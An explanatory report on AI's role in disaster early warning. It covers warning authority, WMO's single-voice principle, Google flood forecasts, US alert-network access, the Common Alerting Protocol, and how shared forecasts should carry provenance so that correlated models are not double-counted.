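# Human oversight and deference in AI systems for disaster warning and emergency management

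## How disaster warnings are made and where AI takes part

A disaster warning is a message that a flood, storm, wildfire, earthquake or other hazard is about to reach a place, usually with advice on what to do. Weather services and river agencies take measurements and make forecasts, an official decides whether to warn, networks carry the message, and the public has to act on it. The warning authority is the body or official legally entitled to issue the warning for a given hazard and area. Computers have long helped at every stage, but machine learning is newer. It is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program derives its rules from data, whereas older software follows equations or instructions that people wrote. Its use raises the question of human oversight, meaning the ability of an informed person to monitor a system, reject its output and stop it.

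Much of the current work on AI in warnings belongs to Early Warnings for All, a United Nations programme that Secretary-General António Guterres announced in March 2022 to protect everyone on Earth by the end of 2027. One of the bodies behind it is the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency. WMO (2023) describes a multi-hazard early warning system as an integrated system through which people learn that a hazard is coming and how they and their governments can limit the harm. The programme has four "pillars": knowledge of risk, monitoring and forecasting, delivery of warnings, and preparedness. According to The Standard's *Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks*, 136 countries had some early warning capacity by November 2026, but only 64 had it in all four pillars. The article also reports that the head of the UN's disaster risk office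 thought the 2027 target was unlikely to be met.

One argument for investing in early warning systems is that countries with substantial to comprehensive systems have disaster mortality 6.1 times lower than countries with limited to moderate ones, according to UN figures in allAfrica's *From Japan to Rwanda, Early Warnings Are Saving Lives* (2026). Countries that can afford good warning systems can usually also afford sturdier houses and better hospitals, so the warnings probably account for only part of the gap.

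### One flood, from the gauge to the doorstep

England is a well-documented example of the chain. The Environment Agency manages the risk of flooding from the country's main rivers and has a statutory duty to warn the public.

A flood warning begins with measurements from radar and rain gauges, which record the rain, and river gauges, which record the rising water. When an instrument fails, members of the public sometimes notice first. *Transforming the flood service* (2020), a British government blog post, gives the example of a user who reports a faulty river gauge and asks staff to repair it. AI plays no part in this example, or in the work of more than 60 volunteers in an eastern suburb of Lima who measure rainfall themselves, at least one with a homemade gauge, and send the readings to the authorities by WhatsApp.

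For other hazards, AI has had its clearest effect at this step. *Cultivating trust in AI for disaster management* (Kuglitsch, Pelivan and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Eos*, describes a network of 1,050 cameras in California that uses image-recognition software to look for smoke and notify local fire departments. In its first two months, the network correctly identified 77 fires before anyone had called the emergency number. To judge the software, we would also need to know how often it mistook fog or dust for smoke and how many fires it missed. Google pools motion readings from Android phones to detect earthquakes.

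The next step is the forecast. In England, the Flood Forecasting Centre, a partnership between the Environment Agency and the Met Office (the national weather service), forecasts floods around the clock. Its strategic plan for 2025 to 2027 sets a minimum of 12 trained hydrometeorologists (specialists in both weather and rivers) and six duty managers. Flood forecasters generally work in two stages. A weather model predicts the rain, and a hydrological model converts the rain into river flow. The forecasters then compare that flow with the level at which the river leaves its banks.

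Traditional weather models use the equations of physics to calculate the next state of the atmosphere, one small time step after another. An AI weather model instead learns from decades of observations and earlier model output how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. Training it takes a lot of computation, but running it afterwards takes little. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental institute, runs such a model daily, and WMO's *Artificial intelligence* lists others at the national services of Germany, Canada and the United States. ECMWF claims gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on some measures, for about a thousandth of the energy per forecast, according to Digital Watch's *World Meteorological Organization*. Forecasting centres still run both kinds side by side, partly because an AI model may do worse where observations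 are sparse, in rare events, and in conditions unlike its training data. Extreme floods are rare, so a model's good average score is weak evidence that it will forecast one well.

Someone then has to decide whether to issue a warning. The Environment Agency's Flood Warning Duty Officers work from an incident room and choose between a flood alert, a flood warning and a severe flood warning. They draft, issue, update and remove the messages. WMO's rule that a country's weather and water service should be the "single official and authoritative voice" applies to this step because it restricts who may issue a warning, even though anyone can produce a forecast.

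Duty officers also use AI to help create warnings, according to the software company Intersec. *Next service warning citizen and internal user*, a British government assessment of the agency's replacement system, identifies Intersec as the supplier of the officers' new tool. Intersec (2026) reports that its "Smart Alert Assistant", deployed in England, helps them create flood warnings in seconds instead of minutes, with a human always overseeing the result. The company gives no error rates, and it is not clear from the time saved whether officers read a finished draft as closely as one they had to write.

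The Environment Agency sends warnings by text, email and telephone, and where there is a risk to life it can also alert every mobile phone in an area. It first did so in the early hours of 23 May 2024, alongside a severe flood warning for two hamlets on the River Roe, south of Carlisle, according to its *Advances in flood forecasting* (2024). Mobile networks cover 98.9% of the world's population, yet around 140 countries have no inclusive mobile warning system, according to *Early Warnings for All* (2025), a leaflet from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications.

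Developers are building AI tools for this step that translate alerts into local languages or sign language, or generate text for the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), the standard format in which institutions exchange, update and cancel alerts. In Liberia, ITU and its partners combined an AI-generated population map with data on network coverage and flood-prone areas, and found the places where people at risk have no signal at all, so better translation would not help them.

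The last stage is the response. In a 2025 poll that The Standard cites, 80% of people who had lived through a disaster in the previous five years had received at least one warning. But in low- and lower-middle-income countries, more than half of the people who got a warning could not act on it. A tea farmer in Rwanda's Karongi district was able to reinforce her terraces and store her dried leaves after she learned through women's cooperatives, text messages, radio and loudspeakers that heavy rain was expected within 48 hours. AI contributes to the response mostly in advance, for example through simulated floods that help officials in Tonga plan evacuations. Chatbots can also advise people during an emergency, though Kuglitsch and colleagues warn that they may generate convincing answers that are wrong and even dangerous.

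### Informing, recommending, issuing

How much a mistake by any of these systems matters depends on what checks its output goes through before it reaches the public. Some systems inform an official. Examples are AI rainfall forecasts and the smoke detection sold by Pano AI, whose human analysts verify each detection before passing it to the fire service. Other systems recommend an action, either by proposing a warning for a certain area or by drafting one that is ready for the officer to send. A third group issue alerts themselves, without anyone approving the individual message.

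The same model can serve in any of these roles. A flood model informs when its predictions appear on a forecaster's screen. It recommends if engineers add a rule that proposes a warning whenever the predicted level passes a certain mark, and it issues warnings if they connect that rule to the phone network. The recommending role is the least stable, because an officer with forty drafts to approve in one night may approve them all unread. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequate checking. The term also covers relying on the absence of an alert, as when a watch officer stops looking at the hills because the camera software has reported no smoke.

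Earthquake warning is the main field in which automated systems issue alerts themselves, since the shaking may arrive within seconds. These systems do not always use machine learning. A program can calculate an earthquake's location and size from the first waves recorded at several seismometers, using formulas that seismologists wrote. Google's phone-based system does use AI algorithms. Both kinds act without waiting for a person, so the oversight problems that come with speed do not depend on AI.

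### False alarms, misses and lead time

A warning system fails when it warns of a hazard that does not occur (a false alarm) or when a hazard occurs without an adequate warning (a miss). A warning is effectively a miss if its lead time, the interval between the warning and the hazard's arrival, is too short.

After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Kamchatka in July 2025, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent its first messages within ten minutes. Across the ocean in the Galápagos, the authorities moved more than 2,300 people hours before the waves arrived. There was much less time in Nepal in August 2026, when a glacier collapsed and sent a torrent of rock, ice and water down a valley. Monsoon flood warning systems were in place, but the flood swept many people away before the data needed to trigger a warning could be sent. More than 1,000 people died, according to ABC Color's *La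 mortalidad en los países con sistemas de alerta temprana por desastres* (2026). Telephone calls from people further up the valley saved some lives, and Rajendra Dawadi, a headmaster, evacuated 900 pupils without an official alert. The news accounts of the two events describe no use of AI.

With a given forecast, an official can usually reduce false alarms only by missing more disasters, and the reverse. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a river rises to a worrying level 100 times over several decades. The forecast a day ahead gives a 10% chance of flooding on 60 of those occasions, 40% on 30 and 80% on 10. If the percentages are accurate, floods follow on 6, 12 and 8 occasions, 26 in all. The number of missed floods and false alarms then depends on how high the forecast chance must be before the official issues a warning.

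| Warn when the chance of flooding is at least | Warnings | Floods with a warning | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 2 | 18 |
| 40% | 40 | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| 10% | 100 | 26 | 74 | 0 |

The forecast is identical in every row. A better forecast, with more of its percentages close to 0 or 100, would reduce both errors, and this is the main promise of AI models. Waiting also reduces them, because a forecast six hours ahead is normally more certain than one a day ahead, but waiting leaves the official less lead time.

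A simple way to set the threshold is to compare the expected costs of warning and not warning. Let *p* be the chance of a flood, *C* the cost of acting on a warning, and *L* the loss that acting would avert if the flood came. Warning costs *C* whether or not the flood comes, while not warning costs *pL* on average, so warning has the lower expected cost when *p* is greater than *C/L*. If an evacuation costs a twentieth of the loss it would avert, the threshold is 5%. An official who followed this rule on the river above would warn all 100 times, and 74 of those warnings would be false alarms.

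The rule assumes that people respond to the seventieth warning as they did to the first, which is doubtful. It also measures deaths, lost harvests and closed shops on a single scale. A model can estimate *p*, but *C* and *L* depend on judgements about whose losses count and how much, and whoever programs a threshold into an automatic system makes those judgements in advance. Kuglitsch and colleagues therefore ask developers to explain to users which threshold triggers a warning and how much uncertainty is tolerable.

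### What is in use and what is still on trial

In July 2026 in Geneva, the Early Warnings for All AI group launched a two-part UN survey of AI in early warning (UN-SPIDER, 2026). ITU's *Leveraging AI to Enhance Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems* is a report by several agencies, and ITU's *AI Solutions Catalogue for Early Warning Systems* grades tools by readiness. The report draws on case studies, partners' experience and research, according to the summary by the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR, *Leveraging AI to enhance multi-hazard early warning systems*). It therefore describes what exists but is not a full count of what warning authorities use. The table compares some of the catalogue's grades with WMO's account of forecasting.

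| Use of AI | Step in the chain | Status | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily and medium-range weather forecasts | Forecast | Operational | WMO |
| Gas sensors that detect wildfires within minutes | Observation | Operational or commercial | ITU |
| Conversion of emergency information into sign language | Delivery | Operational or commercial | ITU |
| Forecasts for the next few hours, and for seasons | Forecast | Many in testing or pilots | WMO |
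| River flood forecasts, with Google and four national services | Forecast | Pilot | WMO |
| Maps of people beyond the reach of mobile alerts | Delivery | Pilot | ITU |
| Generation of warning text for CAP messages | Decision and delivery | Pilot | ITU |
| Translation of official alerts into local languages | Delivery | Proof of concept | ITU |

ITU's top grade needs some caution because it combines "operational" and "commercial" systems, so a product on sale can earn it even if no warning authority relies on it. Google's Groundsource, which has the same grade, extracts records of past floods from public reports, 2.6 million so far. These records are valuable for flood research, but Groundsource does not issue warnings. Despite these limits in the grading, AI is most firmly established in weather forecasting, where the output normally passes through a professional before reaching the public.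 Tools that write or translate the warning itself are mostly still on trial. If Intersec's assistant works in England as the company describes, it is further along than most such tools.

As these tools move into daily service, one company's model may run on a second institution's data and shape a third institution's warning. The organizations involved need to settle three questions before the next disaster. What information should a system pass along with a forecast so that the institution receiving it can evaluate it? When should a system wait for a human authority, or defer to one, even if its own estimate differs? How should people stop a system, take over its task or retire it without interrupting warnings?

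## Who has the authority to warn the public

Predicting a flood, publishing the prediction and telling people to leave their homes are separate powers that three different organizations may hold. Prediction takes data, a model and people who can run it. The law determines who may publish a prediction, and countries differ in how far they restrict forecasts and warnings from outside government. Only public bodies have the legal authority to tell people what to do, and the law often divides the task among them. For example, a weather service may warn of a cyclone while a mayor or governor decides whether to order an evacuation.

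Google publishes flood forecasts but cannot order an evacuation. By March 2024 its Flood Hub website gave river forecasts up to seven days ahead in more than 80 countries, according to Google Research's *Using AI to expand global access to reliable flood forecasts* (2024). A company's flood map and a government's warning may appear on the same phone screen, where the difference is easy to miss. Someone who reads that the river will flood tomorrow may well take it as advice to leave, whether it came from the company or the government.

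### The World Meteorological Organization's position

WMO wants each country's national meteorological and hydrological service (its weather and river forecasters) to remain the official source of warnings. It held this position before the current AI weather models existed. In 2022 the trade magazine Meteorological Technology International reported on a resolution in which WMO called the national services the "official and authoritative providers" of early warnings.

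In October 2025 the World Meteorological Congress, the assembly of WMO's member states, applied the principle to AI. The Congress changed the rules for early warning services in Resolution 1 of WMO's *Cg-Ext(2025) resolutions* (2025), and in Resolution 3 it began work on a strategy for bringing AI into WMO's worldwide network of forecasting centres. In Resolution 4, the "Call to All Stakeholders", it appealed to governments, companies and universities to develop AI forecasting together.

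When it released the Call, WMO (2025) stressed the importance of the national services' "single official and authoritative voice" and insisted that AI must complement existing forecasting methods, not replace them. WMO was more specific in the draft it had circulated to its members and to AI companies (*Input to the draft Congress statement*, 2025). It said developers should respect each state's rules on warnings and its "sovereign right" to organize its own weather services, credit the national services whose data they use, and help poorer countries to catch up. Companies are not members of WMO, so the Call is not binding on them and WMO can only try to persuade them.

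The new rules for early warning services are firmer, but they bind governments. *Endorsement of Early Warning Services Technical Regulations by the World Meteorological Congress*, by WMO's Secretary-General (Saulo, 2026), describes them as a framework for designing and running national systems. WMO (2026) explained in a letter the following month that each member state "shall" designate the "official provider(s)" of its warnings and define their responsibilities. Because the rules allow more than one provider, a government can name one body for storms and another for floods and still comply, as England does with the Met Office and the Environment Agency. Yet in its papers for the Congress, WMO said the rules were meant to achieve effective warnings from a "single official and authoritative voice", without unnecessary conflict with national law. In practice, then, "single" has to mean one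 official source for each hazard and area.

WMO has long let governments choose the official source of warnings. In a 2019 letter to executives at AccuWeather, Amazon and other companies, it wrote that its regulations must not conflict with national sovereignty over warning policy. WMO's 2025 Congress went a little further and wants countries to write the national services' role into law, according to WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025).

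WMO and ITU also keep a Register of Alerting Authorities, which gives each designated institution a unique identifier to put in its CAP messages. WMO (2024) said the register exists because warnings now travel through so many websites and social media platforms. An app developer can use the identifier to tell an official alert from an imitation. But the register does not prevent anyone from publishing their own forecast.

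### The argument for a single voice

Andrew Tupper, WMO's chief of early warning services, defended the principle in an interview in Tonga, which appears in Fiji Sun's *‘Don’t switch your brain off’* (2026). Put as an argument, the case runs roughly as follows:

1. People act later, or not at all, when they receive conflicting messages.
2. Only an accountable public body can properly weigh the local consequences of a warning.
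3. Therefore one such body should issue the warnings for a given hazard and area.

Tupper supports the claim about conflicting messages by imagining a community that hears "five different contradictory things" from apps and social media as a cyclone approaches. People would plausibly hesitate, but the example is hypothetical, and he doesn't measure how long they would hesitate or how many would stay put. The harm also depends on the messages disagreeing. A private forecast that agrees with the official warning may make people more willing to move.

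A private flood forecast cannot contradict an official one in a country whose national service issues no flood warnings. Such gaps are common. Down To Earth's *‘No one should die for lack of warning’* reports that WMO assessed 62 countries and found that half had only basic capacity to monitor hazards and another 16% had less. Health Policy Watch's *WMO Calls for Countries to Ramp Up Early Warning Systems* reports that the situation was worst in countries affected by conflict and violence. People on an unmonitored river may have to choose between a company's forecast and none at all. If two companies forecast the same river and disagree, however, there is no official forecaster to settle the disagreement.

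The claim about accountability is partly that somebody must answer for a mistake. Tupper points out that "You can't take AI to court", which is true of the software, but the company that runs it can be sued. The main difficulty is that the company may be abroad. A government can dismiss the head of its own weather service or change the law under which the service works, but it has little power over a foreign firm that shows flood maps to its citizens.

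Deciding whether to evacuate a village also takes local knowledge, such as which bridge floods first, whether the shelter is open and how people took the last false alarm. Nearing and Cohen (2026) explain in *The next chapter in flood resilience* that Google's flood model predicts a river's daily flow from weather forecasts and data on climate, soils, terrain and land cover. The model does not use local facts of this kind, or supply the costs and losses that an official must weigh before issuing a warning.

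A legal mandate to warn the public does not ensure that a weather service knows how to reach people with disabilities. In September 2026 Sainimili Tawake, who heads the Pacific Disability Forum, told the region's weather directors that several of their services had no procedure for issuing warnings in text, audio and visual form together. Budgets for such work were rare, according to Fiji Sun's *Early warning system endorsements must turn to action* (2026). A service that has not planned for deaf or blind residents will probably underestimate what an evacuation demands of them. Tawake also praised Fiji's weather service, which had worked with five organizations of people with disabilities to set requirements for four of its products. A village committee or an aid group may know what these residents need before the national service does.

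The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than WMO's slogan suggests. Each hazard and area should have one official warning, issued by a body accountable to the people it warns, and others should not issue competing instructions. The argument does not show that others should withhold their forecasts. It also does not help people when their authority fails to act, because they get no warning if that authority is the only source.

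### Google's river forecasts and the national services

Google began forecasting floods in 2018 with a pilot in the Ganges-Brahmaputra basin in India. Its forecasts have since reached people in several ways, and who decides what to tell them depends on the way the forecasts are delivered.

The most direct arrangement is to publish forecasts straight to the public. Google shows flood information on Search, Maps and Flood Hub, according to its *How we’re helping partners with improved and expanded AI-based flood forecasting*. No national official needs to approve each forecast, so this can work where the national service is weak or has no website. This arrangement is also the most likely to produce the contradictions Tupper fears, because Google and the national service may assess the same river on the same day without consulting each other.

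In Nigeria, Google has supplied forecasts to aid organizations. According to Google's *How AI flood forecasting can help communities in need*, the UN's humanitarian office used them from August to October 2023 to produce flood alerts for its staff in the country and for other relief groups, which were to pass the information to first responders and residents. The following year, the charity GiveDirectly used Google's data to receive alerts for individual villages in Kogi state, on the Niger. Diaz and Royz, writing from Google's side, report that the company's charitable arm funded GiveDirectly and the International Rescue Committee to help deliver cash to 7,500 people. A charity that hands out money before a flood does not need the legal power to order anyone to move. Its false alarms also do less harm than a needless evacuation, since a poor family can use the money even if the river doesn't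 flood.

In a third arrangement, the national service uses the model itself. WMO, Google and the services of the Czech Republic, Nigeria, Uruguay and Viet Nam have piloted AI river forecasting in different climates and on different kinds of river. WMO's account of the pilot gives no accuracy figures, so it is better evidence that the services were willing to try the method than that it works equally well in all four countries.

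Nearing and Cohen, who work at Google, report that in tests with the Czech Hydrometeorological Institute, the AI forecasts were about as good as those from traditional models that hydrologists had adjusted to local rivers. A well-equipped service would therefore gain little accuracy from the AI models but could save money and effort, since Nearing and Cohen describe them as relatively easy and inexpensive to train. The Czech institute also wrote an adapter that connects the model to Delft-FEWS, a platform that many flood forecasting agencies already use, so forecasters can run it as part of their normal work.

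In June 2026 Google released the model's code for anyone to use. A national service with enough staff, computers and records can now train the model on its own river data without giving that data to Google, so the institution with the authority to warn the public can also control the prediction. On Google's own benchmark, the latest version extended the period of reliable forecasts by six days on rivers with gauges but by only one day on rivers without them, compared with the previous version. The countries with the fewest gauges, which often have the weakest warning services, therefore gain least from the improvement.

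WMO is also considering using its own network of centres to pass national services forecasts from companies, universities and other outside producers, which it calls "non-traditional sources". A WMO pilot study of global river flood forecasts is meant to produce proposals for common formats, accuracy checks and conditions for admitting such products. If WMO adopts such a scheme, a small service could receive several forecasts in one format and compare them before issuing a warning.

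A national weather service can also obtain AI forecasts without relying on a company. In Malawi, forecasters run a model from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute with software from ECMWF and compare its output with their existing forecasts. WMO says the project has improved forecasts and that other countries with limited resources are watching it. The Malawian service would still depend on foreign institutions for the model, though these are public.

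### Access to the alert network in the United States

In the United States, anyone may publish a weather forecast, but only authorized public agencies may send a message through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS). The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs IPAWS, which delivers alerts to mobile phones, radio, television and weather radio. The government built it after criticism of its response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Neither IPAWS nor its access rules depend on AI.

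Federal, state, local and tribal agencies can apply to use IPAWS. An agency signs an agreement with FEMA, trains its staff and requests permission to send certain kinds of alert in a certain area. A state official normally has to approve a local agency's request. FEMA then provides digital credentials. To send an alert, an official writes a CAP message in compatible software and signs it with the credentials. FEMA's server checks the message before passing it to broadcasters and phone companies.

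Many agencies can issue official warnings. The National Weather Service can warn of a flash flood while a county tells residents which streets to evacuate. Each agency's permissions limit what it may send and where, but two agencies with overlapping areas may still disagree.

An AI tool has no authority of its own in this system. If a county buys a program that drafts alerts, the program works within the county's permissions, and the county remains responsible for what goes out. FEMA's server checks the sender and format of each message, but it can't check how carefully an official reviewed the text or whether the hazard is real. If the county let the program use its credentials to send messages without an official's approval, the network could deliver the program's mistake as an official alert. The county can lower this risk by keeping the credentials out of the drafting tool, so that a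 person has to sign each message in a separate step.

The access rules also apply only to the official network. A company that controls an app or a phone's operating system can send alerts to the same phones without using that network. Google sends earthquake alerts this way, including a false one in Brazil.

### Replies from developers and from the Pacific

Private developers have mostly accepted the official role of the national services. *AI for Meteorology and Hydrology* (Graham, 2025), a Google presentation to WMO's forum for public and private organizations, describes the company's tools as support for those services. Google Research's *Flood forecasting resources* lists governments, international bodies and charities as users too, and says the aim is to provide life-saving information to both agencies and communities. Google's practice departs from a strict reading of the single voice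 by including communities. Google is in a supporting role when a service runs its open code, but it informs the public directly when it puts a flood forecast on Maps. The best defence of this is that the forecast may reach people whom no official warning would reach.

Véronique Bouchet, who directs WMO's science and services department, told a workshop in Brussels in December 2025 that wider use of AI in disaster management would depend on closer cooperation between public and private partners (WMO, *Fostering global cooperation on AI for early warning systems*, 2026). She also said that national services must remain the authoritative source. In June 2025, WMO announced that its new advisory group on AI would include experts from private companies (WMO, 2025).

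Smaller national services could benefit the most from private forecasts, but they also risk losing the most authority to them. In 2026, WMO consulted services in developing countries about trust, authority, access to AI and the roles of public and private organizations. That September, Pacific governments set out their priorities at two meetings in Nuku'alofa, Tonga.

Tonga's Deputy Prime Minister, Viliami Uasike Latu, argued at the opening of the meeting of the region's weather directors that a weather service should be judged by whether the right information reaches the right person in time to act, not by how sophisticated its technology is (Fiji Sun, *'No community should be too remote for weather warnings'*, 2026). He was asking this of public services, including for people on outer islands. But a company could cite the same standard in its own favour if its app reached an island before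 the official warning did.

The ministers who met the following week wanted outside money and technology to go through an institution the region controls. In their declaration, they backed the Weather Ready Pacific Programme as the "Pacific-led mechanism" for forecasting and warnings, and called on companies as well as governments and donors to align their investments, according to PINA's *Pacific Ministers renew commitment to stronger, more integrated weather, climate* (2026). Tonga's Prime Minister, Lord Fatafehi Fakafanua, cited a new weather radar in his country, others to follow in Samoa and Solomon Islands, and hundreds of observing stations across fifteen countries and territories.

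Strengthening weak services is slower than opening a foreign company's flood map, but it also improves whatever AI the services later adopt, because a model needs local observations to start from and forecasters need them to check its output. The equipment alone is not enough. Tupper said in Nuku'alofa that a weather station is sometimes installed "but the data goes nowhere". He also suggested that AI could translate official warnings into every local language, send them out and look for signs that people were responding. The cyclone forecasters would still decide the content of the warnings.

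## What an AI forecast must carry when institutions share it

Once a weather station has a working connection, the receiving office needs to know what kind of information it is getting and what to do with it. For example, if a gauge upstream of the hypothetical town of Millbrook reads 2.1 metres and rising, that reading is raw data. A 40% chance that the river will flood the town tonight is a forecast, "warn Millbrook" is a recommendation, and "leave Mill Lane now" is an instruction.

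Each of these gives the receiver a different job. Someone who receives raw data has to check that the gauge works and estimate what the reading means for the town. Someone who receives a forecast has to decide whether 40% is high enough to act on, given the consequences of a false alarm or a missed event. A recommendation already includes a judgement about those consequences, so the receiver has to ask whose judgement it was and whether it suits Millbrook. Someone who receives an instruction from the warning authority mainly has to check that it is genuine and carry it out.

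Mistakes are likely when the sender and recipient disagree about which of these was sent. A forecasting centre may believe it has warned a district, while the district files the message as background information. The opposite error occurs when a flood map turns red at a threshold some engineer chose, and an official treats the colour as a considered recommendation.

### A flood alert in the Common Alerting Protocol

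CAP, the shared format for alerts, has labels that can prevent some of this confusion. The standards consortium OASIS published the current version, *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, in 2010, years before the present AI weather models. A CAP message is a text file with named fields, which phone networks, broadcasters and websites can convert into their own kinds of warning.

The outer part of the file identifies the message. *Sender* is a globally unique name for the originator, and *identifier* is the originator's label for the message. *Status* shows whether the message is an actual alert, an exercise, a test, a system message or a draft. *Message type* shows whether it is a new alert, an update, a cancellation, an acknowledgement or an error notice. *Scope* can be public, restricted to people with an operational need, or private to listed addresses. *References* lists the earlier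 messages that an update replaces or a cancellation withdraws.

The inner part describes the hazard. *Urgency* runs from "Immediate" through "Expected" (act within the next hour) and "Future" to "Past", and *severity* from "Minor" to "Extreme". *Certainty* can be "Observed", "Likely" (above about 50%), "Possible" (about 50% or less) or "Unlikely" (close to zero). All three also allow "Unknown". The sender must describe the *area* in words and can add a polygon or circle on the map. *Expiry* is the time when the information lapses.

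In the example below, at 14:00 the agency responsible for Millbrook forecasts a 40% chance of flooding, and at 19:30 it raises the forecast to 75%. By 23:00 the river is falling and has stayed within its banks.

| Field | Alert | Update | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | MB-1 | MB-2 | MB-3 |
| Sender | floods.example | floods.example | floods.example |
| Sent | 14:00 | 19:30 | 23:00 |
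| Status | Actual | Actual | Actual |
| Message type | Alert | Update | Cancel |
| Scope | Public | Public | Public |
| References | none | MB-1 | MB-1 and MB-2 |
| Urgency | Future | Expected | |
| Severity | Moderate | Severe | |
| Certainty | Possible | Likely | |
| Area | Mill Lane | Mill Lane and Station Road | |
| Expiry | 06:00 | 06:00 | |
| Instruction | Move valuables upstairs and watch for updates | Go to the school on Hill Road now | |

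The cancellation has empty cells because the standard permits a cancellation with no description of the hazard. Software can look up MB-1 and MB-2 and remove them, but a resident would learn nothing from the message, so the agency should add a sentence about the falling river. If a display misses the cancellation, the warning will still disappear at 06:00, when it expires. The expiry time is optional, and if the sender leaves it out, each receiver can choose how long to keep showing the alert.

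The certainty field leaves out much of what a forecaster knows. Chances of 10% and 40% both become "Possible", and 51% and 99% both become "Likely". If it makes sense to evacuate Millbrook's hospital above a 5% chance of flooding and to close the main road above 30%, an official who sees only "Possible" can't tell whether to close the road. OASIS lets senders put the percentage in the free text, or describe several probability bands in one message, but it doesn't require either.

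The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) is used for public warnings, but it also suits sharing between institutions. A forecasting centre can restrict a message to officials and set the response type to "Assess", meaning that they should evaluate the information. OASIS advises against using "Assess" in public warnings. A program that writes warnings can mark its text "Draft" until an officer approves it. *Artificial intelligence for communications* (2025), a non-binding technical report from a group that ITU formed with WMO and the UN Environment Programme, recommends that AI alerting systems follow a standard such as CAP.

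### What the standard leaves out

CAP has no standard place for most of a forecast's provenance, the record of which data, model and person produced it. The sender field identifies an agency, and an optional source field can name an operator or a device. OASIS planned for automated messages, and in one of its scenarios sensors on a beach exchange CAP messages and set off tsunami sirens without human involvement. Setting off a siren only takes a rule applied to a few readings, whereas an official who receives an AI forecast has to judge whether to believe it.

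At a minimum, the official would need five further pieces of information. The entries for Millbrook are again hypothetical.

| Information | Example | Use to the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | RiverCast 4.2, run at 12:00 | Shows whether this is the version that the receiver tested |
| Inputs | National rain forecast from 06:00; no data from the upper gauge since 11:20 | Reveals stale or missing data |
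| Calibration | Past forecasts near 40% preceded floods in 15 of 60 cases | Allows a correction to the stated chance |
| Known blind spots | No training examples above 3.8 metres; no account of debris at bridges | Shows when to rely on other evidence |
| Human approval | Duty forecaster checked the rain input at 13:40; nobody checked the flood map | Shows which parts a person has examined |

Forecasts that give a 40% chance of flooding are well calibrated if floods follow about 40% of them. In the example, floods followed only 25%, so an official who closes the road when the chance reaches 30% would close it based on the stated 40% but leave it open based on the corrected 25%. However, sixty cases is a small sample and probably includes no extreme flood.

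ITU warns that many AI methods fit their training data too closely, which can make their forecasts overconfident and possibly unsuitable where the stakes are high. Its survey of the field, which draws on 590 articles from 2018 to 2021, is partly out of date. It describes AI weather models as needing breakthroughs to match physics-based ones, but forecasting centres now run AI models every day. The warning about overconfidence is less dated because extreme floods are still rare in the training data.

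AI systems also have different blind spots. According to ITU, an earthquake warning model will not work reliably on signals outside the range of magnitudes and frequencies in its training data. ITU also describes FloodSENS, which maps floods in satellite images, including under partial cloud. In its developers' tests, it was right more than 90% of the time on average, but its performance varied unexpectedly. That average is also less impressive than it sounds, because a map that shows no flooding is 95% correct when water covers 5% of the image. A rescue team would want to know how many flooded streets the program missed and which parts of the map it inferred through cloud.

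The entry for human approval has to include what the person checked. An officer who compared the forecast with the latest gauge readings and one who only corrected the warning's spelling might both report that they "approved" it, and the next institution could not tell from a ticked box which check was done.

CAP can hold all this information because its *parameter* field accepts any name with any value, but agencies don't have to use the same names. If one agency writes "model_version" and another writes "forecast_engine", the receiver's software will probably ignore both. WMO's pilot study of flood forecasts from outside producers is meant to propose common formats, so it would be a natural place to agree on a list of names. Longer documents can go in an attached file, with a digest (a short code computed from the file) that lets the receiver detect whether the copy has changed.

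Software can process most of the information sent with a forecast and show the duty officer only the exceptions, such as a gauge that has stopped reporting or a river level above the range in the model's training data. Without that filtering, it would be fair to object that too much is being sent, since an officer at two in the morning won't want to read a model's history. Phone alerts to the public don't need to include any of this information.

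### When two agencies agree because they use the same model

Provenance matters most when several institutions send the same warning. Suppose that heavy rain leads to a flood 10% of the time. A model warns before 90% of the floods, and also warns on 10% of the occasions when no flood comes. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a flood after one warning is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 50%.

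The same calculation can be done with counts. Out of 10,000 spells of heavy rain, 1,000 lead to floods. The model correctly warns of 900 of these floods and gives false warnings for 900 of the other 9,000 spells, so half its warnings are right. The table adds a second warning from another agency.

| Warnings received | Before a flood | With no flood | Chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning from one model | 900 | 900 | 50% |
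| Warnings from two independent models | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| Warnings from two agencies that relay one model | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| Warnings from two partly dependent models | 855 | 495 | 63% |

If two agencies use independent models, the second model repeats only a tenth of the first one's false alarms. If both relay the same model's forecast, the second warning always accompanies the first and adds no evidence. An official who treated the agencies as independent would then believe a flood was 90% likely when the evidence supported only 50%.

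The last row is closer to what most officials will face. It assumes the second model reproduces the first one's result half the time and otherwise makes its own errors, with the same overall accuracy. The combined chance is then 63%, much nearer to the figure for a single model than to that for two independent models. Models from different companies may depend on each other in this way if they use the same rain forecast or were trained on the same river records. National services that train Google's open flood model on their own data will have different versions, but those versions will share its design and perhaps its weather inputs.

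Agreement between agencies is just as misleading when neither issues a warning. In this example, the chance of a flood is about 1.2% after one model gives no warning, and would fall to about 0.14% if a second, independent model also gave none. If both agencies are relaying the same model, the chance remains 1.2%, roughly nine times what the official might assume. Even a careful official cannot correct this form of automation bias without knowing where the forecasts came from.

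CAP makes it harder to spot when two agencies' alerts come from the same model run, because their messages have different senders and identifiers. OASIS suggests plotting warnings from many systems on one map so that officials can look for patterns, but a cluster of alerts on that map might come from a single model run. OASIS also sees an advantage in sending people the same alert through several channels, since they are more likely to act on it. That may well be true, but the extra channels don't make the alert more likely to be correct. If each message listed its model and inputs, a receiver could count the independent sources instead of the messages.

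### Early notice before the Ahr valley flood

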